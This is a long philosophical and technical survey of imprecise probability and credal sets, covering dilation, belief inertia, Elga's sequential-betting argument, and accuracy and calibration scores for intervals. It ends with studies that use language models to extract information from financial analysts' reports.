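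Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, shows that this answer cannot be extended to continuous quantities. He starts from three plausible claims:

- Someone could suspend judgement about the value of a continuous quantity X.
- If she does, she is not more confident that X lies in one interval than in another of the same length.
- She then also suspends judgement about 1/X, which describes the same thing.

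With a single function, the second claim requires a uniform distribution over X, but a distribution that is uniform over X is not uniform over 1/X. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a real example from climate science, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. Suppose a crystal takes between one and two hours to fall a kilometre, so its speed is between 0.5 and 1 km/h. If the distribution over times is uniform, there is a 1/3 probability that the crystal takes less than 80 minutes, which means it falls faster than 0.75 km/h. The upper half of the speeds therefore gets 1/3 and the lower half gets 2/3, although she was supposed to have no opinion about the speed.

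A set that contains every probability function over the range satisfies all three claims, if we say that someone is more confident of one thing than another only when every function in her set agrees. She is then no more confident of one interval of times or speeds than of any other. But this also applies to intervals of unequal length, so she is not more confident that the crystal takes between 60 and 114 minutes than that it takes between 114 and 120. The set avoids the contradiction by leaving her with almost no opinions, which few people would want from a forecast.

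A more developed Bayesian reply is the rule of *maximum entropy*. Among the functions compatible with the evidence, it selects the one with the largest value of:

H(p) = − sum over x of p(x) log p(x)

This value is largest when the probability is spread as evenly as the evidence allows. In Ellsberg's urn, the rule leaves red at 1/3 and gives blue and yellow 1/3 each. But the result depends on how we describe the possibilities, as it did when the doctor divided influenza into two types. Jon Williamson, who defends the rule, replies that the choice of a language already encodes some of our evidence. This reply is reasonable where scientists have grounds for preferring one description, but it helps little with a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and nobody has a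 natural list of what might come next.

### Undecided or indifferent

Being indifferent between two options means judging them equally good. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argues that an undecided person, who has made no such judgement, may be right not to make one.

Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, has a medical example that can illustrate this. A cheap blood test cannot distinguish type A from type B. In a sample of eight people, it finds five who are A or B, one who is AB and two who are O. Two treatments for a disease differ in how well they work for each type:

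| Treatment | A | B | AB | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

"Type A" is another rough event, with a probability between 0 and 5/8. If all five doubtful people are type A, the first treatment has an expected effectiveness of 0.425 and the second 0.4875. If all five are type B, these figures are reversed. A doctor with only the cheap test therefore has no basis for ranking the treatments.

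Now suppose the first treatment becomes better by 0.01 for every blood type. If she had been indifferent, she would now choose it. But the first treatment is still worse if the five people are type A, at 0.435 against 0.4875, so she can reasonably remain undecided. Indecision and indifference therefore lead to different behaviour, contrary to a common behaviourist objection.

Kaplan holds that such gaps in an agent's preferences are sometimes obligatory. Complete preferences of the standard kind would give every claim an exact probability, which is more than the evidence supports. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, reports that Kaplan calls this "the sin of false precision". Kaplan's view also yields a credal set. To build it, we take every way of completing the agent's preferences that meets the usual axioms and collect the probability functions that fit them.

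A precise Bayesian can point out that the doctor has to choose anyway. Giving the second treatment makes sense only if at least half of the five doubtful people are type A, and she might as well state that estimate so that others can check it. Kaplan answers that having to name some number does not give her a reason to name 0.8. I think that is correct for a single decision, but the need to choose becomes a stronger argument when people face a series of decisions.

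### Prices that need not meet

In Walley's theory, the two ends of a probability interval are a person's highest buying price and lowest selling price for a bet. She can therefore suspend judgement in practice as well as in thought, by refusing to trade at prices between them. A precise Bayesian cannot, because if buying at some price has expected value e, selling at that price has expected value −e, so at least one of the two is acceptable to her.

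In Ellsberg's urn, her buying price is 0 for a ticket on blue and 0 for a ticket on yellow, but she would pay up to 2/3 for the pair. Exactly one of the two tickets pays 1 whenever the marble is not red, so the value of the pair does not depend on the unknown proportion of blue to yellow.

Williamson objects that we learn too little about belief from such prices. A person may accept only excellent odds because she dislikes gambling, and a bookmaker with an exact estimate in mind may set different buying and selling prices to make a profit. We learn more if someone has to name one price at which she would either buy or sell. This is a good objection to inferring a credal set directly from anyone's prices, and Walley accepts that most models of this kind describe only part of a person's willingness to bet. But Kaplan's complaint applies to a forced price, which may reflect the demand for a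 number more than the evidence.

### Whether the sets describe vagueness

None of these arguments depends on vague language. Each of Ellsberg's marbles is definitely red, blue or yellow, and the urn contains a definite number of each. Xiao and Zang are therefore right to distinguish ambiguity from vagueness, and the case for credal sets is mostly about ambiguity. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, which defends such sets, Bradley adopts ecologists' distinction between uncertainty about the world and uncertainty that arises because language fits nature inexactly. He is mainly concerned with uncertainty about the world.

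Levi distinguishes badly measured credences from indeterminate ones, and this distinction is not about vagueness either. On what he calls the "black box" reading, a person has one exact probability function, and the set contains the candidates for it. On his own reading, every function in the set is permissible for calculating expected values, and none is the hidden correct one. Only the second reading can justify the choices in Ellsberg's urn, because a single hidden function would have to make red both more and less probable than blue. Levi adds that even superhuman reasoners should sometimes have indeterminate credences. They could know exactly which functions they allow, so indeterminacy need not involve borderline cases.

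The philosopher Scott Sturgeon comes closer to connecting the two subjects. He holds that evidence and attitude must match in character, so that sharp evidence warrants a sharp attitude and fuzzy evidence warrants at best a fuzzy one. Lyon reports that Gregory Wheeler criticised Sturgeon's use of this principle to relate full belief to partial belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the case for credal sets needs only some evidence that permits or requires an imprecise attitude, not a general matching rule.

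The general rule seems too strong. The description of Ellsberg's urn contains no vague terms, yet it leaves the probability of blue open. Conversely, the vague statement that John is tall can make a listener practically certain that he is over 150 cm. Carr (2019) rejects even the weaker claim, arguing that someone with imprecise evidence can have a sharp credence and be uncertain about what she ought to believe.

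### Vague credence

Lyon assumes the matching principle and thinks it counts against reading credal sets literally. Suppose someone says that *about* 30 of the 100 balls in the urn are black and that the rest are red or blue. When exactly 30 balls were black, the upper limit for blue was 0.7. Now it could be 0.69 or 0.72, and the evidence does not favour either. Lyon concludes that the credence in blue should itself be vague, so that neither a number nor an interval describes it exactly. He considers such cases normal, because so much of our evidence is testimony in vague words.

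The range of probabilities given by a set of functions has exact ends, which raises the same difficulty as the exact edges of the boundary region in a rough set. Rinard, in *Imprecise Probability and Higher Order Vagueness*, compares this difficulty to higher-order vagueness and argues that accounts of belief always have to trade accuracy against specificity. Saying only that someone believes, disbelieves or suspends judgement is accurate but unspecific. A single number is specific but often inaccurate, and a set of functions is also inaccurate because the ends of its range are too exact.

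David Christensen had already defended sets of probabilities as useful approximations, comparing them to the northernmost and southernmost latitudes that maps give for Lake Champlain. The lake's shore has no exact edge, but two latitudes are still much better than one. Patrick Maher objected that the limits of a rational credence in intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy are much less definite than those of a lake. He preferred a single number as the simpler idealisation.

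Lyon's own model lets each probability function belong to the set to a degree, as in Zadeh's fuzzy sets. He represents his credence in rain with a curve that peaks at a probability of 0.8. With the curve scaled to a maximum height of 1, functions that give rain a probability of 0.70 belong to degree 0.53, and those that give it 0.69 belong to degree 0.46. An interval from 0.7 to 0.9 would include the functions at 0.70 and exclude those at 0.69.

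The curve fades gradually, but it contains many more exact numbers than an interval does, so it does worse on *nothing added* even if it gives a better picture of the credence. Lyon admits that the curve's exact shape is arbitrary. He treats all three models as imperfect summaries, in which a number gives the centre of a credence and an interval gives its spread. This is sensible, but it weakens the complaint about false precision. If every model is too precise, a Bayesian can defend a single number as the most convenient, and the choice between models depends on whether the spread matters for the purpose at hand.

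The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a practical reason to stop at sets of probabilities and not go on to sets of sets, on the grounds that we should add layers only as far as the problem requires, just as we account for the moon when predicting tides but ignore it when calculating a cannonball's path. Another possibility is to keep a single credence function and apply supervaluationism to the word "credence", as one might to "tall". The mathematics looks much like that of a credal set, but the imprecision is in our description of the believer.

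Philosophers have also begun to examine the vagueness of belief itself. Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, distinguishes vague states of believing from beliefs with vague contents, such as the belief that John is tall, and argues that these states affect how we ought to reason. For example, a neighbour may be fairly confident that John's employer will survive the year while it is unclear whether she believes it. *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* (Keefe 2026) calls such borderline beliefs "vague beliefs" and holds that we need them to describe how people commit themselves without certainty. But vague belief in this sense is compatible with precise probabilities, because a neighbour whose credence was exactly 0.87 could still be a borderline believer, just as a man of exactly 175 cm is borderline tall.

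## Objections to sets of probabilities

Critics of credal sets usually accept that evidence can be thin. They object to the results of using such a set to learn from new evidence, choose between bets or issue forecasts.

### Evidence that widens an interval

When the doctor with the patient table learned that her next patient had flu, the probability that he had the symptoms of p2 and p5 went from exactly 1/3 to an interval from 0 to 2/5. If she had learned that he did not have flu, the interval would have been 0 to 2/3. She therefore knew in advance that either laboratory result would replace her exact probability with an interval around it. Philosophers and statisticians call this *dilation*.

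In 2010 the philosopher Roger White made the effect look absurd with an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. Take a claim X about which a spectator knows nothing at all. White, who knows whether X is true, writes whichever of "X" and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin's own markings and tosses it, and it lands with "X" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if X is true. If one function in the spectator's credal set gives X the credence x, Bayes' rule gives:

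p(heads | "X" faces up) = (x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x

Her set contains a function for every x from 0 to 1, so her credence in heads goes from exactly 1/2 to the interval from 0 to 1. If "not X" had faced up, each function's probability for heads would have moved to 1 − x, giving the same interval. White objects that someone who knows nothing about X seems to learn nothing about heads from seeing "X" face up. He adds that if she knows her credence will be 0 to 1 whatever she sees, it should be 0 to 1 already.

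Defenders reply that the writing on the coin is relevant, since it has no bearing on heads only if x is exactly 1/2. Someone nearly sure of X would rightly take it as strong evidence of heads, and someone nearly sure that X is false would rightly take it as strong evidence of tails. If people with different precise credences in X watched the toss together, their credences in heads would all start at 1/2 and end far apart, without any of them making a mistake. The spectator's set contains all of their opinions.

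The reply to White's second point is that each function's expected later credence in heads is 1/2, because x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2. The two final states also differ, although their intervals are the same. After seeing "X", the spectator knows that heads and X are either both true or both false, and after seeing "not X", she knows that exactly one of them is true.

Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, describe a medical case in which dilation is easier to accept. A clinical trial randomly gives one of two patients, Oreta and Tang, the first treatment and the other the second. By symmetry, the probability that Oreta will improve more is 1/2. Once the assignment is known, the probability depends on which treatment is better, and if nobody has any idea, it can be anything from 0 to 1. The exact 1/2 came from the random assignment, so it is not surprising that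 it disappears when the assignment is revealed.

A finer table never widens a boundary, but this does not show that rough sets handle dilation better. The approximations depend only on what is certain, and reliable evidence never makes a certainty doubtful. Dilation concerns how probability is spread over the cases that remain in doubt. In White's example, it is uncertain whether the coin landed heads or tails both before and after the spectator sees the writing, so the rough description of "heads" does not change.

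Dempster's rule, one of three updating rules that Gong and Meng compare, avoids the widening here. It starts with a mass of 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails, leaving X open in both cases, and then removes whatever the writing rules out. This leaves 1/2 on "heads and X" and 1/2 on "tails and not X". The credence in heads stays at 1/2, but the spectator now has a credence of exactly 1/2 in X, about which she knew nothing. The rule fails *nothing added*, because a coin toss is no basis for a credence in an unknown claim.

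Dilation can give someone a reason to pay to avoid information. Suppose the spectator can buy a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if the coin landed heads. Before she looks at the coin, the ticket has an expected gain of 0.10. After she looks, the expected gain is anywhere from −0.40 to 0.60, and if she goes by the worst case she will refuse the ticket. If she foresees this, she should be willing to pay up to 0.10 not to look. A precise Bayesian never has such a reason, because free information never lowers her expected gain, as I. J. Good proved in 1967. Defenders of credal sets have recovered only part of his result.

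### Starting from complete ignorance

One objection to sets of probabilities is the problem of *belief inertia*. Someone with no idea how a coin is biased might want to include every possible prior in her credal set. Suppose she then sees seven heads in ten tosses. For any number r between 0 and 1, her set contains a function that gave probability 1 from the start to the chance of heads being r. No mixture of heads and tails can change that, so this function still gives heads on the next toss a probability of r. Her interval for heads on the next toss is therefore still 0 to 1, and it would be the same after ten thousand tosses.

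Walley accepted the result as a consequence of starting with no prior information, but pointed out that learning is possible with priors that are almost vacuous. Suppose some evidence is a thousand times more likely if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If the prior interval for the hypothesis is 0 to 1, it stays 0 to 1. If it is 0.01 to 0.99, the posterior interval runs from 0.91 to almost 1.

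For coins, Walley's remedy is to limit how stubborn a prior can be. We can describe a standard prior for the chance of heads by two numbers: its initial estimate t, and the number s of imaginary tosses that the estimate is worth. After seven heads in ten tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is:

p(heads) = (7 + s × t) / (10 + s)

Walley fixed s and let t take every value between 0 and 1. If s is 2, the lower limit is 7/12 and the upper limit is 9/12. Before the first toss the interval is still 0 to 1, so the model begins with no opinion about the next toss and learns anyway. The interval depends on s as follows:

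| Value of s | After 7 heads in 10 tosses | After 70 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 to 0.73 | 0.69 to 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.69 to 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Choosing s concedes something to defenders of precise probabilities. Nothing about an unknown coin supports s = 2 over s = 3, which would give an interval from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model fails *nothing added* in the same way as a single prior. The concession is limited, because the interval for a larger s always contains the interval for a smaller one. Choosing 2 therefore only sets an upper limit on how many tosses the initial estimate is worth, and does not require claiming that it is worth exactly two.

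But the upper limit on s can have strong consequences. After seven heads in ten tosses, a person using s = 2 would pay up to 0.58 for a ticket that pays 1 if the next toss is heads. For an ordinary coin this would be a mistake, because a fair coin gives seven or more heads in ten tosses about 17% of the time. Long experience of coins is equivalent to thousands of imaginary tosses, and the limit prevents the person from using it. A precise Bayesian who treats every bias as equally likely, which amounts to setting s at 2 and t at 1/2, gets 8/12, the middle of Walley's interval. She can fairly ask why someone willing to choose s should refuse to choose t. The best answer is that t represents which way the coin leans, and the person has no evidence about that before the tosses.

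Another remedy is to change the learning rule instead of the priors. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests discarding functions that made the observed evidence very improbable. If we drop every function that gave the ten tosses less than a tenth of the probability that the best function gave them, the interval for the next toss shrinks to about 0.37 to 0.93. But the threshold of a tenth is arbitrary too, and the rule discards functions that the evidence has not refuted.

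Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif (2026), in *From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules*, derive a rule of this kind from general principles. They use a *possibility function*, which gives each hypothesis a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with the most plausible given 1. To update it, we multiply each degree by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to the evidence, and then rescale so that the largest degree is 1. If every bias starts with degree 1, the biases with degree 0.1 or more after the ten tosses are again those from about 0.37 to 0.93. With this rule, someone can learn from complete ignorance without a threshold, but the rule still has a parameter for how fast she learns, and the evidence alone does not determine it.

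### Two bets that guarantee a profit

Indecision that is reasonable for a single choice can be costly in a series of choices. Elga imagines someone who is offered two bets on a claim H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, one immediately after the other. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. She knows in advance that she will be offered both bets and will learn nothing about H in between. Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5.

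Suppose her interval for H is 0.3 to 0.7. Her expected gains in dollars are:

| Choice | If H has probability 0.3 | If 0.5 | If 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Only B | −2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A precise Bayesian refuses A only if her credence in H is above 0.6, and refuses B only if it is below 0.4, so she never refuses both. For someone with the interval, some probability functions in her set favor each bet and others oppose it. If that makes each bet optional, she may refuse both, although she would have been better off taking both whether or not H is true. Elga argues that no plausible rule for choosing with an interval prevents this, and concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise credences.

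Levi and Walley both proposed rules that allow her to refuse both bets, and so to give up a guaranteed $5. Levi openly accepted that she could refuse both, because he saw no obligation to judge the two bets by the same probability function.

Under the *midpoint rule*, she bets as if the probability of H were 0.5, so she takes both. Elga objects that this makes the interval pointless. If the evidence does not support a probability of exactly 0.5, it is hard to see why it should support paying up to exactly $50 for a ticket worth $100 if H is true. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he adds an observation by the philosopher Sarah Moss that the rule can lead to bets that fit no probability function. Suppose a marble is red, blue or yellow and nothing more is known. Each colour has the interval 0 to 1, so under the rule a ticket paying $1 if the marble is that colour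 is worth 50 cents. Someone who bought all three tickets at that price would pay $1.50 for a certain $1.

According to the *narrowing* proposal, acting changes her credences. If she refuses A, she drops every function that favoured it, her interval shrinks to 0.6–0.7, and she then accepts B. Elga replies that this would make her confident of rain just because she put on a poncho, and confident of dry weather if she had put on a suede jacket. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, argue that it can be rational to move from an imprecise state to a precise one without new evidence, though never the other way. This would make narrowing permissible, but the proposal needs it to be required.

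Two other proposals leave her credences unchanged. In one, refusing A commits her to a plan to accept B. In the other, refusing both is an irrational sequence even though each refusal is individually rational. Elga compares two situations. In the first, a woman who cares only about money has refused A and is now offered B. In the second, she is offered only B. Her beliefs and the possible payments are the same in both, so he concludes that she must be free to refuse B in both or in neither. Both proposals therefore require a past choice to matter to someone who does not care about it. Many people would accept this, since plans are useless if nobody keeps them, but it adds a substantive requirement to the theory.

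Elga originally thought that going by the worst case would also allow her to refuse both. Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich showed that it does not, and he corrected this in the errata:

1. If she has accepted A, adding B guarantees $5, while keeping A alone could have an expected loss of $2.50. She will therefore accept B.
2. If she has refused A, accepting B could have an expected loss of $2.50, while refusing it costs nothing. She will therefore refuse B.
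3. She can foresee both outcomes, so she chooses between a certain $5 and nothing, and accepts A.

This solution needs no plans or promises, because once she holds A, accepting B is attractive in itself. Its drawback, as in White's example, is that a person who decides by the worst case will sometimes pay to avoid information.

Bradley and Steele (2014) answer in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that a person with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices. They think a decision rule may permit refusing both bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia supports them by comparing this case to choices between goods that people may find impossible to rank, such as two careers or two holidays. A series of such choices can also leave people worse off than they needed to be. If Elga's argument were valid, it would show that any two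 goods can be ranked, which seems too strong a conclusion to draw from a pair of bets.

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo summarized Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do as much good as possible, including through donations. He agreed with Elga and therefore rejected an argument that uses imprecise probabilities to conclude that people have no impartial reason to prefer any action over another.

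A commenter objected that someone who knows that bet B is coming has four options from the start, and that accepting both bets beats refusing both in every case. Grilo responded with objections that he had asked the AI model Claude to write on Elga's behalf. The main one was that the bets arrive one at a time, so once she has refused A, the comparison gives her no reason to accept B. The commenter's objection holds if she can make one decision and keep to it, but not if she decides afresh each time.

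### Whether accuracy can favour an interval

Forecasters need a reason to report what they believe. For precise credences, a *strictly proper* score provides one. Suppose a forecaster pays the penalty from Lindley's argument, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If her credence is p and she reports q, her expected penalty is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The expected score is smallest when the reported probability q equals the forecaster's own probability p, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* that intervals have no similar score, because no strictly proper score gives a single number to lower and upper forecasts.

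Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, gives a simple argument for a related result. She considers a coin whose chance of heads is known only to lie between 0.05 and 0.95, and asks whether aiming for accuracy could require an interval instead of a credence of 0.5.

Suppose accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and, for precise credences, equals 1 minus the squared penalty. Suppose also that a scoring system gives the interval 0.05 to 0.95 an accuracy of 0.75 if the coin lands heads, the same as a precise credence of 0.5. If the interval scored higher than the precise credence for tails, it would be more accurate for tails and no less accurate for heads, so nobody should ever have a credence of 0.5, even for a fair coin. If it scored lower, nobody should ever have the interval. A defender of intervals can accept neither conclusion, so the two must also tie for tails.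 The same argument applies to any interval. Some precise credence always matches the interval's score for heads, because accuracy for heads rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the credence in heads rises. For every interval there is therefore a precise credence that is exactly as accurate, however the coin lands.

A defender might object to measuring the accuracy of an interval with a single number. Schoenfield's second argument allows any kind of score, as long as it depends only on the credences and on what is true. The interval from 0.05 to 0.95 and the credence 0.5 both treat heads and tails alike, so each gets the same score however the coin lands. If the interval were better when the coin lands heads, it would also be better when it lands tails, and 0.5 would never be reasonable. So the interval is never more accurate than 0.5. By the same reasoning, 0.5 is never more accurate than the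 interval, so the aim of accuracy could not require a credence of 0.5 even for a coin known to be fair. She concludes that people who base all the rules of belief on accuracy should not even permit intervals.

The arguments are valid, and they are a problem for Joyce in particular, who defends both credal sets and the view that rules of evidence serve accuracy. They do little to challenge someone who thinks that a credence should be no more definite than the evidence, as well as accurate. *Nothing added* is such a requirement, and a credence of 0.5 in an untested coin can violate it without being less accurate than an interval.

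Urbaniak, in *Imprecise credences can increase accuracy wrt. claims about expected frequencies*, replies that Schoenfield considers too few claims. Suppose someone picks at random between a coin with a 0.3 chance of heads and one with a 0.5 chance, and tosses it. A precise credence of 0.4 seems to commit its holder to the view that the share of heads would approach 0.4 in the long run, which is certainly false. Holding the set containing 0.3 and 0.5 does not commit anyone to that view. But a Bayesian's credence of 0.4 in one toss is an average over the two coins, not a forecast of the long-run share. She can give the shares 0.3 and 0.5 a probability of 1/2 each and the share 0.4 a probability of 0, so the example does not show that she is less accurate.

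Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, finds that only some measures of accuracy, combined with some decision rules, support imprecision. Jason Konek has constructed scores that depend on how much weight a person gives to the worst and best cases, like the weight the doctor used to choose between treating and testing. These scores make intervals reasonable for cautious people, but much of the justification then comes from caution, when it was supposed to come from accuracy.

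Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, change the set-up instead. They first confirm a strong form of the negative result by showing that any score that never penalises an honest imprecise forecaster must give every forecast the same score. A forecaster with a set of probability functions often cannot rank two possible reports, because some of her functions favour one and some the other. They therefore add a user of the forecast, who tells the forecaster the rule the user will follow to turn an interval into a decision.

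A simple case shows why that is not enough and how they complete it. Suppose the forecaster's interval is 0.3 to 0.7 and the user always acts on the midpoint. Reporting 0.4 to 0.6, or just 0.5, then earns the same reward as the honest report. Now suppose the user waits for the report, draws a weight w between 0 and 1 at random, and acts on:

w × lower limit + (1 − w) × upper limit

If w is 1/4, the honest report gives 0.6, while a report of 0.4 to 0.6 gives 0.55. A forecaster who knows only that any weight may come up, and who judges her prospects by the same weights, does best by reporting both limits correctly. Singh and colleagues prove this for credal sets in general. The method can elicit honest intervals from experts. But after each draw of w the user scores a precise forecast, and the forecaster has to evaluate it with a precise probability, so the result does not show that having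 an interval makes anyone more accurate.

Forecasters can also be judged by *calibration*, which compares their forecasts with how often the events happen. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) extends it to intervals by requiring the number of events that happen to lie between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper ones. Someone who gives ten events the interval 0.3 to 0.7 passes if between three and seven of them happen. But someone who always answers "0 to 1" passes every time, so a useful test must also reward narrow intervals. Somebody then has to decide how much to reward them, since narrowing an interval increases the risk of being wrong.

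### Whether probability applies at all

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *Why Not Bayes*, thinks that credal sets stay too close to ordinary probability, whereas the critics so far think that they depart too far from it. He holds that no single logic of evidence suits every subject, and that the probability calculus applies only where facts support it, as they do for dice or insurance. He thinks that elsewhere it produces conclusions without evidence, as in Peter van Inwagen's answer to why there is anything at all. Van Inwagen argues that there is one possible world with nothing in it and infinitely many with something, so if we spread probability evenly over the worlds, the probability that there is nothing is 0. Norton thinks that no calculation could establish so strong a conclusion from so little knowledge.

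Norton proposes a different logic for cases of complete ignorance. Suppose a goblet contains wine and water, and we know only that the ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 2. Spreading probability evenly over this ratio contradicts spreading it evenly over the ratio of water to wine, as happened with the time and speed of the falling ice crystal. He attributes the contradiction to the assumption that support must be additive. In his logic, every claim that is neither certain nor impossible has the same value, I, so "less wine than water", its negation and any narrower range of ratios within either have equal support.

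He regards credal sets as an attempt to extend probability beyond where it applies, by using many additive functions to imitate a logic that is not additive. The imitation is complicated and, in his view, imperfect. He thinks that in a state of complete ignorance, swapping every claim with its negation should leave the support unchanged. A set of probability functions does not allow this, because every function gives "the ratio is below 1.5" at least as much probability as "the ratio is below 1", and the swap would reverse that order.

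Walley represents complete ignorance by giving every uncertain claim a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. Norton accepts this, but only because he sees it as his own value for complete ignorance, I, in another notation. He therefore considers credal sets either inadequate or superfluous, and he expects that every extension of probability will eventually fail to fit some case.

His complaint about swapping is open to doubt. Even someone who knows nothing about the goblet knows that a ticket on "below 1.5" pays whenever a ticket on "below 1" pays, and perhaps in other cases, so she has a reason to prefer the first ticket. The set of functions preserves that reason, but the value I does not, because it is the same for both claims.

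Norton is more convincing about complete ignorance than about partial ignorance, which is far more common. The doctor knows that 1/3 of her patients have the symptoms of p2 and p5, but has almost no idea how many of those have flu. Ellsberg's urn contains 30 red marbles and an unknown number of blue ones. In such cases Norton would need probability for one part of the problem, his neutral value for the other, and a rule for combining them. A credal set represents both parts together, and gives the doctor's interval of 1/2 to 5/6 for flu without further assumptions.

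## Evidence from financial analysts and forecasters on words and numbers

A financial analyst's report gives an opinion of a company in both numbers, such as a forecast of earnings per share, and prose. Xiao and Zang tested whether the prose improves earnings predictions for a reader who already has the numbers. They found that it does, so the prose contains information missing from the numbers.

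### What the prose adds

They scored the tone of each report with FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text that labels each sentence positive, negative or neutral. A whole report's score is commonly calculated as the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones, so a report with 16 positive, 6 negative and 18 neutral sentences scores 0.25. They measured the forecast error as the analyst's forecast minus the earnings the company later announced, so the error is negative when the company earns more than forecast.

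The more favourable an analyst's prose, the better the company tended to do compared with the analyst's own numerical forecast. The tone of the prose also predicted how analysts would later revise their forecasts.

This result counts against the excuse that a Bayesian could give vague information zero weight in a forecast. Suppose an analyst's figures point to earnings of $2.00 a share, while her general impression of the company, which she puts only into words, would point to $2.20 if it were completely reliable. If the impression deserves a weight of w, her best forecast is:

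2.00 + 0.20w

If she publishes $2.00 anyway, her error will average −0.20w, which is zero only if w is zero. Tone did predict errors, so the impressions behind the prose deserved some weight. The revisions support the same conclusion, because a Bayesian who expects to raise her forecast next month should raise it now.

The link between tone and errors was stronger when the analyst's language was vaguer, when uncertainty was higher and when analysts were busier. We would expect the first two results if analysts put into words what they cannot put into figures. The result for busy analysts fits less well, because an analyst with many companies to cover might leave an impression out of her earnings model only for lack of time. Xiao and Zang describe vague knowledge as knowledge that is not "feasible or desirable" to quantify. Few Bayesians would deny that quantifying is sometimes more trouble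 than it is worth, so the dispute is about whether it is feasible, and being busy mostly affects whether it is desirable.

More direct evidence comes from 6,762 sentences in which analysts themselves called their information vague. About 950 of these (14%) contain figures, compared with 43% of sentences overall. This shows that analysts tend to avoid numbers when they think their knowledge is vague, but not that they have to. Because more than half of all sentences have no figures, a sentence without one is only weak evidence that the writer's knowledge was vague.

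### Whether the information resists numbers

The study shows that reports contain information that the analysts' own figures leave out. This information can still be quantified, and the study does so by using FinBERT to turn the prose into a score and a regression to turn the score into an expected error. Suppose that past reports with a score near 0.25 were followed by earnings 4 cents above the forecast on average. A reader of such a report with a forecast of $2.00 would then expect earnings of $2.04.

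The Bayesian listener did the same with "tall", using her experience of how people talk. Records of past reports serve that purpose here, and they are much better documented than her experience.

A defender of the stronger claim can reply that the extra 4 cents reflect the knowledge of the reader, who has thousands of reports to compare, and not that of the analyst, who had only an impression of one company. This is a fair point about the analyst's knowledge, but it makes the claim much narrower, because knowledge that one person cannot turn into a number may still support a number for someone who knows how such statements have turned out.

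A regression run on all the reports at once has the benefit of hindsight, since it uses later reports to interpret earlier ones. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, avoids this problem and predicts share returns instead of earnings. The study uses 1,194,330 reports from 2000 to 2023 on companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American shares. It works as follows:

1. The language model LLaMA3-8B converts the text of each report into a list of 4,096 numbers, called an *embedding*, which places texts with similar meanings close together.
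2. A linear regression, with a penalty that keeps its coefficients small, learns to predict the share's return over the next 12 months from these numbers. For each month from 2005 on, it uses only data from earlier months.
3. An imaginary investor buys the shares with the highest predictions each month and bets against those with the lowest.

This strategy earned an average of 1.04% a month, or 0.68% after subtracting the part explained by Eugene Fama and Kenneth French's standard model of share returns. The text also predicted returns after Lv controlled for changes in analysts' recommendations, earnings forecasts and target prices.

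Portfolios sorted by the tone of the headline or body text did not reliably earn excess returns, so a single tone score for each report loses much of what the embedding keeps. In one report, the analyst downgraded a share because of an industry downturn but still called it "an attractive long-term investment". A tone score could average these two opinions into a neutral score, whereas the model predicted a positive return. A single tone score clearly fails the test of *nothing lost*, but a longer list of numbers does better, so the failure is not evidence against numbers in general.

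Lv also divided the reports into topics and estimated how much each contributed to the strategy's Sharpe ratio, which compares its return with its volatility. Passages about strategy, growth and valuation make up 15% of the text but contributed 41%. Financial analysis is the most common topic but contributed only 16%. One explanation is that a forecast of next year's earnings has no place for an opinion about the next ten years, however exact. The result could also support Xiao and Zang, because people tend to know a company's long-term prospects only vaguely, but the first explanation is simpler.

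A language model's training data might include reports of how the companies fared, so Lv tested four models on the period after their training data ended. The strategies earned between 1.76% and 5.28% a month. This is reassuring for the oldest models, which can be tested on more than five years of later data, but less than a year of the sample remains for a model whose training data end in March 2023.

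Researchers can also convert prose into categories that are coarser than a return forecast. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) includes a prompt that asks a language model to list the valuation methods in a report. For each method, the model must label the implied direction of earnings per share as up, down or "unknown", and rate its confidence in that label as high, medium or low. The "unknown" label works like the boundary region of a rough set.

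### Caution, haste and overreaction

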